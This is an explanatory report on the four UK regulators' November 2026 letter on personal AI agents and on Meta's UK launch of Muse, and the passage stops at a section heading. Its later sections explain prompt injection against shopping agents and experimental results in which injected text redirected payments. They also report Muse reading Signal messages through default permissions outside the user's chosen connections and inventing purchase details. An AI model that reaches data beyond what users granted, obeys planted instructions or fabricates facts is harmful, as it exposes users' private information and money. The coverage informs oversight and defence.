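# The UK regulators' joint letter on personal AI agents (November 2026)

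## Personal AI agents and the four UK regulators

A personal AI agent is AI software that carries out tasks for an individual, such as buying, booking or emailing, through that person's accounts and apps. On 16 November 2026 the heads of four UK regulators wrote jointly to ministers about such agents, and eight days later Meta launched one, called Muse, in the UK. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the Information Commission (still known by its old initials, ICO) and Ofcom wrote through their shared body, the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF). The letter's stated purpose was to update ministers on the regulators' joint work and set out what they expect of firms that bring these products to market (DRCF, 2026).

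The four regulators enforce laws that Parliament wrote mainly to govern personal data, shops and prices, banks, and websites. None of them is an AI regulator, but within a few seconds a personal agent can take actions that fall under all of those laws.

### From answering to acting

Suppose someone needs to get from Leeds to London on Friday morning. If they ask a chatbot for the cheapest train, it will list departures and perhaps give a link. The traveller still has to choose a train, log in and pay. With a personal agent, the traveller might type "get me to London by ten on Friday for under £60". The agent checks the calendar, searches the ticket sellers, picks a train, logs in to a linked account, pays with a stored card and files the ticket. If that train sells out during booking, the agent can try the next one without asking the traveller.

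Unlike a chatbot, an agent uses the information it retrieves in a loop. It plans a step, takes it and plans again, often calling on other software, until it has finished the job. Many chatbots can look up live information such as today's timetable, but the DRCF's *The Future of Agentic AI* (2026), a foresight paper from March, says explicitly that retrieving information does not by itself make a system an agent.

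The paper uses a five-step scale for how much an agent does alone. A "tool" does only what the user asks in the moment, such as summarising a document. An "assistant" can plan a few steps and propose the next one, but leaves the user to carry it out. An "operator" handles a limited job from start to finish once the user has authorised it. A "collaborator" starts and coordinates work without constant prompting, but still needs approval for high-impact decisions. An "autonomous actor" makes decisions and manages resources with little human help. In March 2026 the DRCF put most practical deployments at the assistant or operator level and regarded the top two levels as still largely theoretical. The ticket-buying agent is an operator. Whether a product belongs higher up the scale depends a good deal on how often it stops to ask the user.

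The DRCF's paper uses "agent" more broadly than this, to include systems that work for businesses. The insurer Allianz, for example, has seven specialised agents that together process a single claim for spoiled food. Personal agents work for the customer. An issue brief from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) uses a classification from the think tank New America that places them inside consumer apps such as calendars and travel planners. That makes them attractive for what the DRCF calls "life admin", meaning renewing policies, sorting out bills and booking holidays, but it also means they need access to a large part of someone's life.

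### What each regulator does

The ICO enforces data protection law, chiefly the UK General Data Protection Regulation, and the rules on cookies and tracking. Its remit covers the whole economy, including public bodies. It probably has the broadest authority over personal agents, because an agent can do very little without personal data. An agent reads the user's inbox, holds their address and card details, and passes some of this on to sellers. The ICO also takes an interest in decisions that software makes about people without meaningful human involvement, when those decisions have legal or similarly serious effects. Until 30 September 2026, one person, the Information Commissioner, held all of the ICO's powers. A board now holds them collectively, but the regulator's role and powers are unchanged, according to a government announcement, DCMS's *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as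 UK's data protection regulator* (2026).

The CMA enforces competition and consumer protection law. Since January 2025 it has also been able to designate the largest technology firms as having "strategic market status" and impose requirements on their conduct. Its role with personal agents covers the user's dealings with the companies involved. It would want to know whether the agent steers people towards sellers that pay its maker, whether the contract terms are fair, and whether a customer can still cancel or get a refund when the agent made the purchase. Competition law would apply if the agent's maker shuts out rivals or if agents that set prices collude.

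The FCA supervises financial firms, including those that handle payments, lend money or sell investments online. A firm needs the FCA's permission, called authorisation, before carrying on regulated financial activities, unless it is exempt. Firms that serve consumers may also have to comply with the Consumer Duty, which requires them to deliver good outcomes for those consumers. The FCA has no rules specific to AI agents, so whether its rules apply depends on what the agent does with money. *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (Albu, 2026) reports that the FCA is mainly concerned with agents that do more than give information and start transactions, move money, arrange borrowing or make investment decisions. Some products may need authorisation when they launch, and others may come to need it as they change. This can affect companies that have never thought of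 themselves as financial firms. The FCA's web page *Our approach to Agentic AI*, published on 24 November 2026, is for technology providers and social media platforms as well as the firms it already supervises.

Ofcom regulates broadcasting and telecoms. Under the Online Safety Act 2023 it also regulates search services and "user-to-user" services, where people come across content that other users post. Its authority over personal agents is the least certain of the four regulators'. An agent that searches more than one website or database for its user might count as a search service. Its provider would then have to assess and reduce the risk of users encountering illegal content, such as fraud, or content that is harmful to children. The DRCF cautions that whether an agent counts as a search service depends on the facts of each case, and that nobody should assume it does.

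### Why one purchase can concern all four

The DRCF's March paper uses an imaginary example to show how the remits overlap. A large UK retailer gives its customers an autonomous assistant that recommends products, books deliveries, applies loyalty discounts and issues refunds. The ICO may ask how the assistant uses purchase histories and whether the assistant alone decides who gets credit. If it recommends store credit or insurance, the FCA has an interest. If it pulls in prices from other retailers' websites, Ofcom might have one too. The CMA would look at refunds, unfair terms and whether the assistant steers customers away from rivals' offers.

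Unlike that assistant, which belongs to the shop, a personal agent is supposed to work for the buyer, but the same four regulators have an interest when the Leeds traveller uses one to buy a ticket. The agent reads a calendar and an inbox, which concerns the ICO. It searches several ticket sellers, which may concern Ofcom. If it prefers a seller that pays its maker a commission, the CMA would want to know whether the traveller could tell. If it then spreads the cost over three months with a loan, or adds travel insurance, that concerns the FCA.

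The same laws apply when people buy tickets by hand, but a search engine, a ticket seller and a lender would normally each do their own part, and the traveller would see each part happen. An agent combines these actions, which the DRCF calls "bundling". A shopping agent might pull personal data from several places, compare products, accept the terms, start the payment, share data with the firms that fulfil the order and send a confirmation, all more or less at once, without the user experiencing any of these as a separate decision. It is then hard to say exactly what the user agreed to, and when the agent should have checked with them.

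Not every purchase will lead to four investigations. A cheap ticket that the agent buys from a single seller, with the traveller's own card, may raise little that is new for Ofcom or the FCA. But makers of general-purpose agents do not know in advance what users will ask their agents to do, so they have to consider all four regimes before launch.

### The forum that links them

These overlaps predate AI agents. *DRCF* (Rijo, 2026), an explainer for the marketing trade press, gives the example of a website's consent banner. The banner is a data protection matter for the ICO. If a dominant platform designs it to draw data towards itself and away from competitors, it is also a competition matter for the CMA. Paid scam adverts on the page involve Ofcom, and also the FCA if they promote unregulated investments.

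The CMA, the ICO and Ofcom created the DRCF in the summer of 2020 to deal with such cases. The DRCF's *Terms of Reference* (2022) date its establishment to June, and it launched publicly on 1 July, the day the CMA published a large study of online platforms and digital advertising. The FCA, at first an observer, became a full member in April 2021. According to the DRCF, its founders thought they could respond better together to digital platforms that operate globally and change their products quickly. Other countries have since adopted the idea. *Collaborative Oversight*, an essay on these forums, lists Canada, the Netherlands, Ireland and Australia among the countries that have one.

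The forum has a small core team, which Rijo puts at around 20 full-time staff, some of them on loan from the regulators. The regulators pay for the forum in equal shares. Their four chief executives set its direction and publish a workplan each spring, and one of them chairs it for a year at a time.

The DRCF has no powers of its own, because it has no basis in statute and is not a legal entity. The DRCF's *Call for Views* (2025) on AI agents, published in October, said that responses would count as sent to each of the four regulators. The chief executives must agree unanimously, and even a unanimous decision cannot direct or compel a member. Any member can leave by giving notice. The forum therefore cannot set binding rules for companies, fine anyone or order a product off the market. If an agent's maker ignores what the regulators have asked for, any penalty must come from one of the four,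 acting under its own legislation and on its own evidence.

In December 2021 a House of Lords committee called the DRCF "a small step in the right direction" and recommended putting it on a statutory footing, with an independent chair and the power to resolve conflicts between its members. The government refused in March 2022, saying that a body able to direct regulators could make their independence and accountability less clear. The DRCF says its voluntary status is an advantage because it lets the regulators respond quickly.

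Personal agents could create tension between data protection and competition policy. Data protection law pushes an agent's maker to collect and keep as little data as it can. Competition policy may favour making it easy for users to take their data, including whatever the agent has learned about them, to a rival product. The two aims are compatible if someone works out the details, and the CMA and the ICO argued in 2021 that their agendas are complementary. But if they disagreed about a particular agent, nobody in the DRCF could settle the matter for them.

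The four regulators have so far acted together. The call for views led to the March 2026 foresight paper, which includes a warning not to take it as policy. On 30 October the regulators went further by publishing *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (DRCF, 2026), a joint statement on how existing law applies to personal AI agents. They sent the letter to ministers 17 days later.

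### Existing law, existing regulators

The UK has no general AI statute like the European Union's AI Act. It relies on the laws that each regulator already enforces. All four regulators agree that those laws apply to AI agents, and that an organisation is just as responsible for complying with them when its software acts with some autonomy.

It is sometimes less clear which organisation is accountable. One company may train the AI model, a second may build the agent around it, and a third may offer the finished product to the public. The DRCF's March paper calls this the "many hands problem" and says each company in the chain should do its part. For instance, the model's provider might build in logging and an emergency shutdown, while the company that deploys the agent monitors its behaviour in use.

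As of March 2026, the UK government held that sector regulators should oversee AI by applying broad principles in a way that favours innovation. It had set out this position in a 2023 white paper and a 2025 action plan. Whether the UK also needs a dedicated AI bill remains in dispute.

That position left at least one gap, because the four regulators think mostly about consumers, and a personal agent could claim a benefit or renew a passport as well as buy a train ticket. In *Latest Agentic Score*, a blog post from the day after the joint letter, Loosemore (2026) praised the regulators and criticised the government. He knew of no senior figure in government who had published a position on how agents may use public services on a citizen's behalf. He worried that if ministers wait, the large technology companies will set those terms.

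## The joint letter of 16 November and Meta's launch eight days later

The DRCF had been working on AI agents for thirteen months when the four regulators wrote to ministers, mostly through consultation and research. The regulators moved faster in the autumn of 2026. Meta released Muse in North America in early September. By the end of November, the regulators had issued a joint statement on personal agents and sent their letter, and three of them had also released their own publications to coincide with Muse's UK launch.

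### From a call for views to a joint statement

The work began with the October 2025 call for views. According to Lewis Silkin's *The DRCF's quiet warning to businesses on agentic AI* (2026), a law firm's summary, respondents recommended several layers of security, including rigorous testing, threat analysis, simulated attacks (red teaming), and ordinary cybersecurity controls alongside tools built for autonomous systems. The DRCF also talked to firms, including the software company Salesforce, through a programme called the Thematic Innovation Hub. Firms told the DRCF that privacy law could take a lot of time to work through, and that start-ups and sole traders in particular needed clearer guidance.

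The foresight paper followed on 31 March 2026. Much of its advice was for businesses thinking of adopting agents. The law firm Lewis Silkin highlights its suggestions that businesses look closely at how much data and system access an agent gets, and that they support open technical standards to avoid being locked in to one supplier. The paper also warns that researchers have seen agents built on language models settle on prices above the competitive level in simulated markets, without being told to. The DRCF made clear that no UK regulator would accept "my agent did it" as a defence. Another law firm, Ashurst, pointed to the growing gap between this approach and the EU's AI Act, which will complicate compliance for companies that operate in both places.

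On 3 June the DRCF turned to consumers with a two-part *Call for Input* (2026). In the first part, which had a deadline of 3 July, the DRCF asked what risks people would accept in return for the benefits of AI. Its examples included agents that make unauthorised or mistaken transactions and agents that collude to raise prices. The DRCF also asked whether simple controls such as "approve before action" would build trust, and whom people expect to answer for harm that AI causes. Another question was whether regulators should impose strict liability, under which a company pays for harm without anyone having to prove it was at fault.

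The second part, open until 2 September, asked what tools would protect people in practice. The suggestions included cooling-off periods, a right to opt out of AI, and duties on firms to deliver fair outcomes, similar to the FCA's Consumer Duty. The DRCF was already sceptical about leaving users to protect themselves, writing that repeated consent requests and long terms and conditions often assume a level of interest or understanding that people may not have. The law firm Wiggin took this to mean that expecting consumers to manage the risks themselves is unlikely to be enough.

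Several of these questions apply directly to a product like Muse, but the DRCF did not treat the answers as urgent. It said they might inform future work such as webinars, roundtables and a forum in 2027. The second deadline passed six days before Meta announced its agent.

That announcement came on 8 September. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) describes a product that people can name, give an avatar and talk to in something like a text thread. It takes more initiative than a typical chatbot and works for longer at a stretch. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) calls it the world's first personal AI agent "built for everyone". Meta released Muse first in the United States and Canada. By early November it had added Mexico, Singapore and Japan, as Ingham reported in *Meta to launch Muse AI assistant in UK within weeks* (2026).

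The UK regulators became busier in October, when the ICO opened a call for evidence on the data protection risks of agents. On 30 October the CMA updated the web page for its research on agents and consumers, and all four regulators published their joint statement. The DRCF explained that its members were preparing for personal agents to become more widely available and used. The statement described each regulator's current work, how they would continue to cooperate, and how existing law applies.

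KBY Technologies' *UK Regulators' Letter on Personal AI Agents* (2026), an article on a technology news site, relays the trade publication CIO's report of the regulators' statement. The regulators listed laws covering competition, consumer protection, personal data, online safety, financial services, payments and cyber security. They wrote that an agent's autonomy "does not diminish the responsibility of organisations that deploy it".

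They also thought that agents could "amplify and accelerate risks and introduce new ones". Ingham quotes their examples: fraud and scams, the sharing of personal information in ways that users do not expect, and misleading recommendations, decisions or information. They said these risks had to be dealt with if the public was to trust the technology. The letter also names the same three risks.

By 9 November Ingham had reported that Muse would reach the UK within weeks, that Meta would announce deals with several retailers, and that senior executives would fly in for the launch. Meta declined to comment. The CMA (2026) said on launch day that it had been talking to Meta for "several weeks", ever since the company told it about the plan. The CMA therefore almost certainly knew that a launch was close when it signed the letter.

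### What the regulators told ministers

The heads of the four regulators sent the letter on Monday 16 November, and the DRCF published it on its website that afternoon. The recipients were the Chancellor, the Secretary of State for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport, the Secretary of State for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, and the Minister for AI. A select committee had congratulated Kanishka Narayan on taking up the AI post, which comes with a seat at Cabinet meetings, in a letter of 4 September (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). Together these ministers broadly cover financial services, data and online safety, consumer law and AI policy, which are much the same areas that concern the four regulators.

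The DRCF's web page gives the letter's purpose but not its contents. The fullest account of the contents is second-hand. KBY Technologies compared two published summaries, by the AI newsletter Resultsense and the legal news service LexisNexis, and Loosemore quotes one sentence of the letter directly. Apart from that sentence, the points below rely on reports of the letter, not its exact wording.

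The regulators described personal agents as a step change in the use of AI and told ministers that several were about to launch in the UK. They saw benefits, particularly in agents that help people save money on everyday purchases, but also questioned how well the public understands how agents work.

The regulators wrote that some firms had engaged "early and constructively" before launch, but that "engagement has not been consistently early or open across the relevant regulators". The complaint names no company. It may refer to Meta, which launched Muse eight days later, but the CMA's mention of several weeks of talks doesn't settle this, because several weeks could be early or late depending on how long Meta had been planning the launch. The phrase "across the relevant regulators" could also describe a firm that talked properly to one regulator and neglected another. For instance, a company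 might go to the ICO because its agent reads email, but not think of the FCA until someone points out that the agent can arrange a loan.

Both summaries contain the same main expectations. A firm must meet its legal and regulatory obligations before launch, which includes checking whether its service needs authorisation or registration. Some financial activities are unlawful without permission, so a firm offering them cannot wait until after launch to get it.

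Firms must also assess the risks of their products and put safeguards in place. The regulators named the same three risks as in October:

- **Fraud and scams.** An agent with a stored card can pay a fake shop as easily as a real one.
- **Unexpected sharing of personal data.** Someone who asks an agent for a train ticket will expect the seller to receive a name and an email address. They will not expect it to receive the rest of their calendar.
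- **Misleading recommendations, decisions or information.** The word "decisions" takes this beyond what a chatbot might get wrong. A chatbot that misreads a timetable gives a bad answer, which the traveller may notice. An agent that misreads it may already have bought the ticket.

(The examples are illustrations and do not come from the letter.)

The regulators say agents must leave their users in control, with a clear understanding of the risks specific to agents. An "approve" button gives little control to someone who does not know what the agent will do next or which of their accounts it will use. That may be why the regulators raised their doubts about public understanding alongside this demand.

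Another expectation protects other companies more than the user. Agents must not undermine the "operational resilience" of the systems they connect to, meaning their ability to keep important services running through a disruption and to recover quickly. For example, if many users asked a popular agent to watch for the same concert tickets, thousands of copies might query one website every few seconds, then all try again at once when it slowed down.

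LexisNexis adds that firms must assess changes to a product against the same requirements, and that their engagement with the regulators continues after launch. This matters more for agents than for most consumer goods, because a software update can give every user's agent a new ability overnight. If an agent can only find flights in November but can take out a loan to pay for them by the following spring, it has become a different product in law, even if its name and icon are the same.

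The regulators also told companies that do business with agent makers that they owe their customers the same duties when those customers act through an agent. Resultsense reports that the regulators mentioned financial services and telecoms firms in particular. A bank that lets an agent connect to its accounts therefore keeps its duties to the account holder, whatever the agent's maker has promised. According to LexisNexis, prospective partners should also talk to the regulators early.

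Companies differ widely on whether they want agents on their sites. KBY Technologies cites a report in The Register on three American examples: Amazon has blocked shopping agents from its main site, Walmart has invited them in through its own gateway, and United Airlines has banned transactions by unauthorised AI bots. KBY expects most UK organisations to fall somewhere in between, and thinks the letter should prompt them to choose deliberately.

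The regulators also warned in the letter that they would not hesitate to use their powers. They can only mean the powers each of them already holds, since the DRCF has none.

### What the letter adds to the October statement

The letter to ministers cannot change anyone's legal duties, and by both accounts the regulators relied entirely on existing obligations. Neither account mentions a request for new powers or legislation.

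Deployers, the organisations that put agents into use, were already responsible before the letter, as the DRCF had said in March and the regulators had said in October. KBY Technologies therefore overstates the change when it heads its commentary with the claim that the letter "moves liability to the deployer". KBY also says, more carefully, that firms now have advance notice that they cannot use the agent as an excuse. That seems right, although firms could have learned this from the October statement.

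The two documents differ most in audience and subject. In the October joint statement the regulators told firms and the public how the law stands, while in the November letter they told ministers how firms had been behaving. Accounts of the joint statement contain nothing like the letter's complaint about late and patchy engagement, its demand that firms reassess a product when it changes, or its message to banks and telecoms companies.

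Firms must comply with data protection, consumer and financial law from the day they launch. The regulators would also like firms to talk to them beforehand, but the law mostly does not require it. The exceptions include firms that need the FCA's authorisation, which have to apply for it. But a company can generally launch a consumer product in the UK without asking the CMA first. A firm that had kept quiet until the last minute might therefore have broken no law, leaving the regulators with nothing to enforce.

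The regulators could still complain in public, and they did so to the people who could change the law. The letter has no legal effect, but it has some force because it puts on record that the regulators asked for early talks and did not always get them. That will make it harder for a company that later gets into trouble to argue that nobody warned it, or for ministers to say that they did not know. Loosemore thought the warning applied to almost every large technology company.

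Resultsense also suggested that the regulators must expect launches soon, since they were writing to ministers only a few weeks after their joint statement. KBY labelled this as Resultsense's interpretation. It held up well, as Muse launched three days after KBY's article appeared.

### Muse reaches the UK

Meta launched Muse in the UK on Tuesday 24 November, eight days after the letter, so the letter does not assess how Muse has behaved in use there. The Politico report *Meta's AI agent Muse launches in the UK* (Clifton, 2026) called Muse the first AI agent product from a Big Tech company to launch in the country. The CMA expects similar products in the coming months.

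*Meta Launches Its Muse AI Agent in the UK* (Faisal, 2026) reports that anyone aged 18 or over can use Muse on an iPhone or Android phone, on the web, or inside WhatsApp, and that Meta plans to add it to its AI glasses later. Muse is free for most people. The heaviest users can subscribe, and Meta takes a fee based on the transactions that Muse helps bring about.

Meta presumably timed the launch for Black Friday, which was three days later. Ingham reports Meta's claim that shopping is the most common use of Muse, and that about one in four users in North America named it. Meta had signed up fourteen retail and travel partners in Britain, according to Business Quarter's *Meta brings agentic commerce to Britain* (2026), including Marks & Spencer, Sainsbury's, Ocado, Argos, Currys, ASOS, JD Sports and easyJet. Their customers can use Muse to find products, compare offers and make purchases.

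None of these partners is a bank or a telecoms company, the two kinds of firm the regulators had mentioned to ministers, but the same principle applies to shops. A customer who buys a faulty kettle through an agent has still bought it from the shop, which has to put things right.

In the United States, Muse can use financial information to help with budgeting. Meta held some abilities back from the UK version, which at launch could not read bank statements or see balances, investments or mortgage details, as Faisal reported in *UK Regulators Put Meta's Muse on Notice on Launch Day* (2026). Meta said it would connect Muse to UK banking services only after talking to regulators and obtaining any licences it needed. This approach is close to what the letter asks for on authorisation and on later changes to a product. The letter may not have prompted it, however, since Meta and the regulators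 had been talking for weeks and Meta may well have settled the UK feature list before 16 November.

Muse must also get the user's separate approval for each purchase, even when the user has already connected the shop and saved a card, according to GeekRadar's *Meta launches Muse in the UK* (2026), which draws on Meta's UK announcement. Meta acknowledged that connecting Muse to other apps is an "act of trust", but insisted that users are in control at every step. *Meta expands Muse to the U.K* (Hutchinson, 2026) described a launch amid continuing security concerns about what user data the agent may be able to reach.

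Ingham reported on 9 November that Muse had more than 11 million users in the United States and Canada. Two weeks later Faisal wrote that it had passed 10 million downloads since its American debut. The figures differ but may well be compatible, because both are minimums and a download is not the same thing as a user. Neither figure shows how many people still use Muse regularly, or how many have let it do more than compare prices. They do show that Muse was already a mass-market product when it arrived in the UK, about eleven weeks after its debut, so the regulators did not have the option of watching a small trial before forming a view.

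### What the ICO, the CMA and the FCA published that day

Within hours of the launch, three of the four regulators had published something. The ICO and the CMA wrote about Muse by name, while the FCA addressed the makers of financial agents in general.

In the ICO's *Statement on UK launch of Meta Muse* (2026), published on 24 November, its chief executive, Paul Arnold, said that agents could save people time and help the economy grow, but that for people to benefit with confidence, "privacy must be built into consumer-facing agentic products from the outset". This has become the best-known sentence of the episode, partly because TechRadar's *'Privacy must be built into consumer-facing agentic products'* used most of it as a headline. Neither of the summaries of the joint letter contains the sentence, and it should not be credited to the four regulators together.

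Arnold said that the ICO had been clear with Meta before the launch about the company's responsibilities, especially to let users and the wider public understand and control how Muse uses their personal data. Meta also agreed to voluntary monitoring and reporting. Arnold did not say that Muse complied with the law, and the statement makes clear that Meta is responsible for ensuring that it does. TechRadar's summary says the ICO and the CMA "worked with Meta to ensure" that the product is compliant, which gives the regulators a larger role than either claimed.

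The CMA's piece, the longest of the three, started from the position that UK consumer protection law applies to personal agents as it does to any other product. Suppliers will always know far more than their customers about how an agent works and where it might fail, so suppliers are responsible for understanding those risks and acting on them. The talks had already led Meta to change its terms and conditions to make them fairer. The CMA did not say which clauses had changed, as Radar Digital's *Meta Muse arrives in the UK after changes required by the CMA* (2026) points out, so outsiders cannot easily tell how much the change matters.

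The CMA also said it was still in discussions with Meta and would review how the company presents Muse to people and how it functions. Faisal quotes its chief executive, Sarah Cardell, as saying, "We now need to examine carefully how Muse actually works in practice." The CMA would "not hesitate to act" if it had concerns, almost the same words the regulators had used to ministers the week before.

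In the rest of its statement, the CMA encouraged people to check an agent's settings when they sign up and regularly after that, and suggested that some might prefer to start slowly and build up. It also issued joint tips with the ICO, such as finding out how much an agent can do without asking and whether a permission covers one task or continues indefinitely. On behalf of the DRCF's members, the CMA set up an online form where people can report their experiences with Muse or any other agent. The form may turn out to be one of the day's more useful results, because regulators can read a company's terms before launch but learn how its product affects customers mainly from customers' reports.

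This advice fits a little awkwardly with the DRCF's own doubts in June that people could manage the risks of AI by reading notices and adjusting settings. The CMA would probably answer that legal responsibility rests with suppliers, as it says several times, and that the advice to users is additional. Even so, on launch day, reading the settings carefully was the main protection new users could apply on their own.

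The FCA contributed its page on agentic AI. Faisal sums it up as a warning to technology companies that the FCA will regulate them as financial firms if their agents start to look like financial advice, financial promotion or a payment service.

Faisal's account of the day does not mention Ofcom, the remaining signatory of the letter. Ofcom's authority over an agent like Muse is the hardest of the regulators' to establish, so it may have had less it could safely say.

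## How a personal agent acts, and how it goes wrong

Suppose a Muse user in Leeds types, "Order my sister some wireless headphones for her birthday, under £150, to arrive by Saturday." This will probably go fine most of the time, but the agent needs someone else's home address, a way to pay, and product pages written by shops that neither the user nor Meta controls. The three risks in the regulators' letter arise at different points in the task, and a safeguard against one often doesn't prevent the others.

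### The request and the plan

The message goes to Muse Spark, the language model that powers Muse. The model breaks the job into steps: find the address, search for headphones, compare prices and delivery dates, get approval, and pay. It also has to fill in details the user left out, such as whether £150 includes delivery, whether a refurbished pair would do, and whether a shop the user has never heard of is acceptable. Muse could ask, but an agent that asks about everything saves the user no time, so it will have to guess at some of these.

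An agent bases some of its guesses on what it remembers about the user. Meta says that Muse can act on details a person mentioned only once, such as a friend's dietary restrictions when it sends dinner party invitations. If the user remarked in October that his sister had taken up running, Muse might look for sports headphones for her. This helps if the memory is right, but a wrong memory affects every later step, and the user sees only a slightly odd choice of headphones.

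Muse suggests tasks without being asked and keeps working after people close the app, returning when something changes or when it needs approval. *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent that books, buys and negotiates* (Constantin, 2026) reproduces a promotional image with the sample message "Halloween is coming up. Want me to order costumes?" A birthday in a calendar could presumably prompt a similar offer.

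### What the agent can reach

Muse does most of its work in Meta's data centres, not on the user's phone. Each user's agent has its own virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own browser. The machine also stores the user's data and the login details for connected services. Each user has a separate machine so that one person's agent can't reach another person's data.

A second program, called Sentinel, runs on the same virtual machine but at a level Muse cannot alter. When Muse proposes an action, Sentinel allows it, blocks it or refers it to the user, according to Axios. Users can let Muse read from a service without letting it change or send anything, and can limit a permission to one task, one transaction or a period of time. Muse can also use stored passwords without seeing them.

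This is a sensible way to build an agent, because language models make mistakes and outsiders can sometimes manipulate them, so it helps to have a separate system control what leaves the machine. But the design depends on the virtual machine staying isolated. *Meta Rushed to Fix Muse ‘VM Escape' Vulnerability Immediately Before Launch* (Koebler, 2026) reported that Meta's engineers hurried to repair flaws in that isolation in the weeks before the American launch.

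It also depends on users knowing what they have allowed. In an interview for *An AI agent sent a stranger to a man’s house* (Sataua, 2026), Veronica Rivera, a security researcher at Georgia Tech, compares using an agent to "handing someone your keys and a to-do list". She says how helpful and how risky the agent is depends on which keys people hand over. In the headphones example, the sister's address might be in the contacts app or in an old email about something else. An agent allowed to search the inbox for it can usually read a lot of other correspondence too.

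Some Muse users did not know what the agent could access. Two days after the regulators wrote to ministers, Reuters published *As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent, early safety mishaps surface* (Paul, 2026), an investigation based on more than two dozen posts that Meta employees had written on internal message boards. One employee wrote that Muse had reminded her to answer a message from her sister on Signal, an encrypted messaging service, although she had never connected Signal to Muse. A colleague replied that on Android phones Muse had permission by default to read push notifications, the previews that appear on screen when a message arrives.

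Signal's encryption gives no protection here. It stops anyone from reading a message while it travels between two phones, but the recipient's phone has to decrypt the message to display it, and software with access to notifications can then read it.

Reuters tested this with staff from Signal and the AI Now Institute, a non-profit that studies the social effects of AI. The testers asked Muse to read Signal messages on several operating systems. On an Android phone, it used the notifications permission. On an Apple laptop, it combined screenshots with accessibility settings, which Apple provides to help people with disabilities use their computers. In both cases, Muse got the text without using the "Connector" tool, where users choose which apps to link.

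The tests show that Muse had the access and could use setup permissions in ways a user might not expect. They do not show how often it reads private messages without being asked, because the testers asked it to. The evidence on unprompted reading comes from the employee's post and a few like it.

Meta's spokesperson called the Reuters examples "isolated incidents" and said that Muse can reach other apps only through permissions that people explicitly grant. A permission that is on by default is hard to describe as explicitly granted, at least as an ordinary user would understand the term. The CMA's advice to check an agent's settings is sound, but these users missed this setting even though they worked for the company that made the agent.

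### Reading pages that other people wrote

Muse now has an address and a budget, and starts looking at shops. From here on, much of the text it processes comes from strangers.

This creates an opening for prompt injection, in which someone plants text in a web page, email or file, and an agent reading it mistakes it for an instruction. Ordinary software keeps commands and data apart, but a language model receives the user's request, its maker's rules and the web page as one run of text, and has to work out from context which parts to obey. It usually gets this right, but nobody has found a way to ensure that it always does. Meta's *Practical AI Agent Security* says this can lead to the theft of private data, actions forced on the user's behalf, and disruption of systems. When buying the headphones, the agent could send the order to the wrong shop, or fill in the order form with far more of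 the user's details than the seller needs.

The same document sets out what Meta calls the "Agents Rule of Two". Under the rule, an agent should have no more than two of these three properties in any one session: it processes text from untrusted sources, it has access to private data or sensitive systems, and it can change things or communicate with the outside world. For example, an agent that reads untrusted web pages and can send messages cannot leak private data if it has no access to any. If a task needs all three properties, the agent should work only under supervision by a person or some other reliable check.

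A shopping agent needs all three almost by definition, because it reads shops' pages, holds an address and a means of payment, and places orders. So by Meta's own reasoning, the safety of a product like Muse depends heavily on Sentinel and on the user's approval, because the model alone cannot be trusted to resist prompt injection. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report* acknowledges that Muse Spark, like many peer models, is susceptible to such attacks when it works as an agent. The report covers the original version of the model. Later versions may well resist better, though they are unlikely to be immune.

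A fraudster doesn't necessarily need any of this. A fake shop can simply advertise the headphones at £89 when everyone else charges £140. People can sometimes spot such a shop because the price seems too good or the website looks wrong. An agent could in principle do better by checking the web address's registration date or whether the company exists. But an agent that ranks shops only by price will put the fake one first.

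The best-known experiment on agents facing dishonest sellers is *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), by Bansal, Hua, Huang and colleagues, mostly at Microsoft Research. They built a simulated market in which customers' AI agents searched for businesses, exchanged messages with the businesses' own agents, and paid for orders such as a restaurant meal or a home repair. The main experiments had 100 customers and 300 businesses, all invented. In one set of tests, some businesses cheated. A few used everyday persuasion, such as made-up credentials or claims of great popularity, and others used prompt injection.

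The results varied widely between models. Claude Sonnet 4 resisted every attack. Gemini 2.5 Flash resisted most of them but gave way to the strongest form of prompt injection. With GPT-4o and two smaller open models, prompt injection redirected all of the payments to the dishonest businesses, and the two smaller models were also swayed by plain boasting. All of these models date from 2024 or 2025 and are well behind what companies now sell, so their scores have little bearing on Muse. The variation matters more, because two agents can look identical to a customer while one is far easier to trick, and the customer has no practical way to tell which one they have.

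### Choosing between products

Even if every shop is honest, the agent must pick one pair of headphones out of hundreds, and it may pick badly.

A personal agent may sometimes make things up. The internal posts that Paul reviewed include cases in which Muse invented information about purchases. If Muse lists a one-year guarantee on a pair of headphones as two years, a user who relies on this has no reason to check, since they used Muse to avoid that chore.

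Other errors are more systematic. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes, Figueroa and colleagues (2025) built a mock online shop and sent agents to shop there. The agents saw the pages much as people do, as images with products laid out in rows. The researchers randomly changed each product's position, price, rating, number of reviews and labels, which let them work out how much each one affected the choice. If agents pick the same toaster more often when it is in the top row, the position is the cause, since the toaster has not changed.

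A product's position mattered a lot. Every model favoured the top row, but different models preferred different columns. The models tended to avoid products marked as sponsored and to prefer those the platform had endorsed. Lower prices and better ratings helped, but by amounts that differed sharply between models. In another test, an AI agent acting for a seller made small changes to a product's description to appeal to the AI buyers. In some cases this substantially raised the product's share of sales, though the product itself had not changed.

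*Magentic Marketplace* found a different bias, in which customers' agents strongly favoured the first offer they received. Answering quickly therefore gave a business an advantage 10 to 30 times greater than offering better quality did. The strongest models came close to the best possible outcome for customers when the search tool returned the right candidates, but they did much worse with realistic search and with more options.

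These biases came from how companies trained the models, and the companies may not have known about them. Nobody paid for them, whereas a maker that takes a commission has an interest in the result, but a user would find either equally hard to spot. (Whose interests the agent should serve is a matter for consumer law.) Sellers have good reason to look for such biases. If agents come to do much of the shopping, there will be people whose job is to find out what makes them choose a product, as there are now for search engines.

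The experiments differed from real purchases in several ways. The simulated customers had fixed tastes and no money at stake. They could not return the headphones, complain, or avoid the shop next time, and no bank was watching for suspicious payments. The experiments also mostly tested a model with a simple set of tools, whereas commercial products add further checks, such as Sentinel. In these respects the tests probably overstate the danger. They may understate it in another, because the dishonest businesses used a fixed list of tricks, while real fraudsters keep whatever works, improve on it, and can easily try again thousands of times. The figures are therefore not a reliable estimate of the share of real orders that will go wrong. The experiments are better evidence about causes, such as how a product's position or the speed of a reply can decide a purchase even when another choice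 would serve the user better.

### Filling in the form

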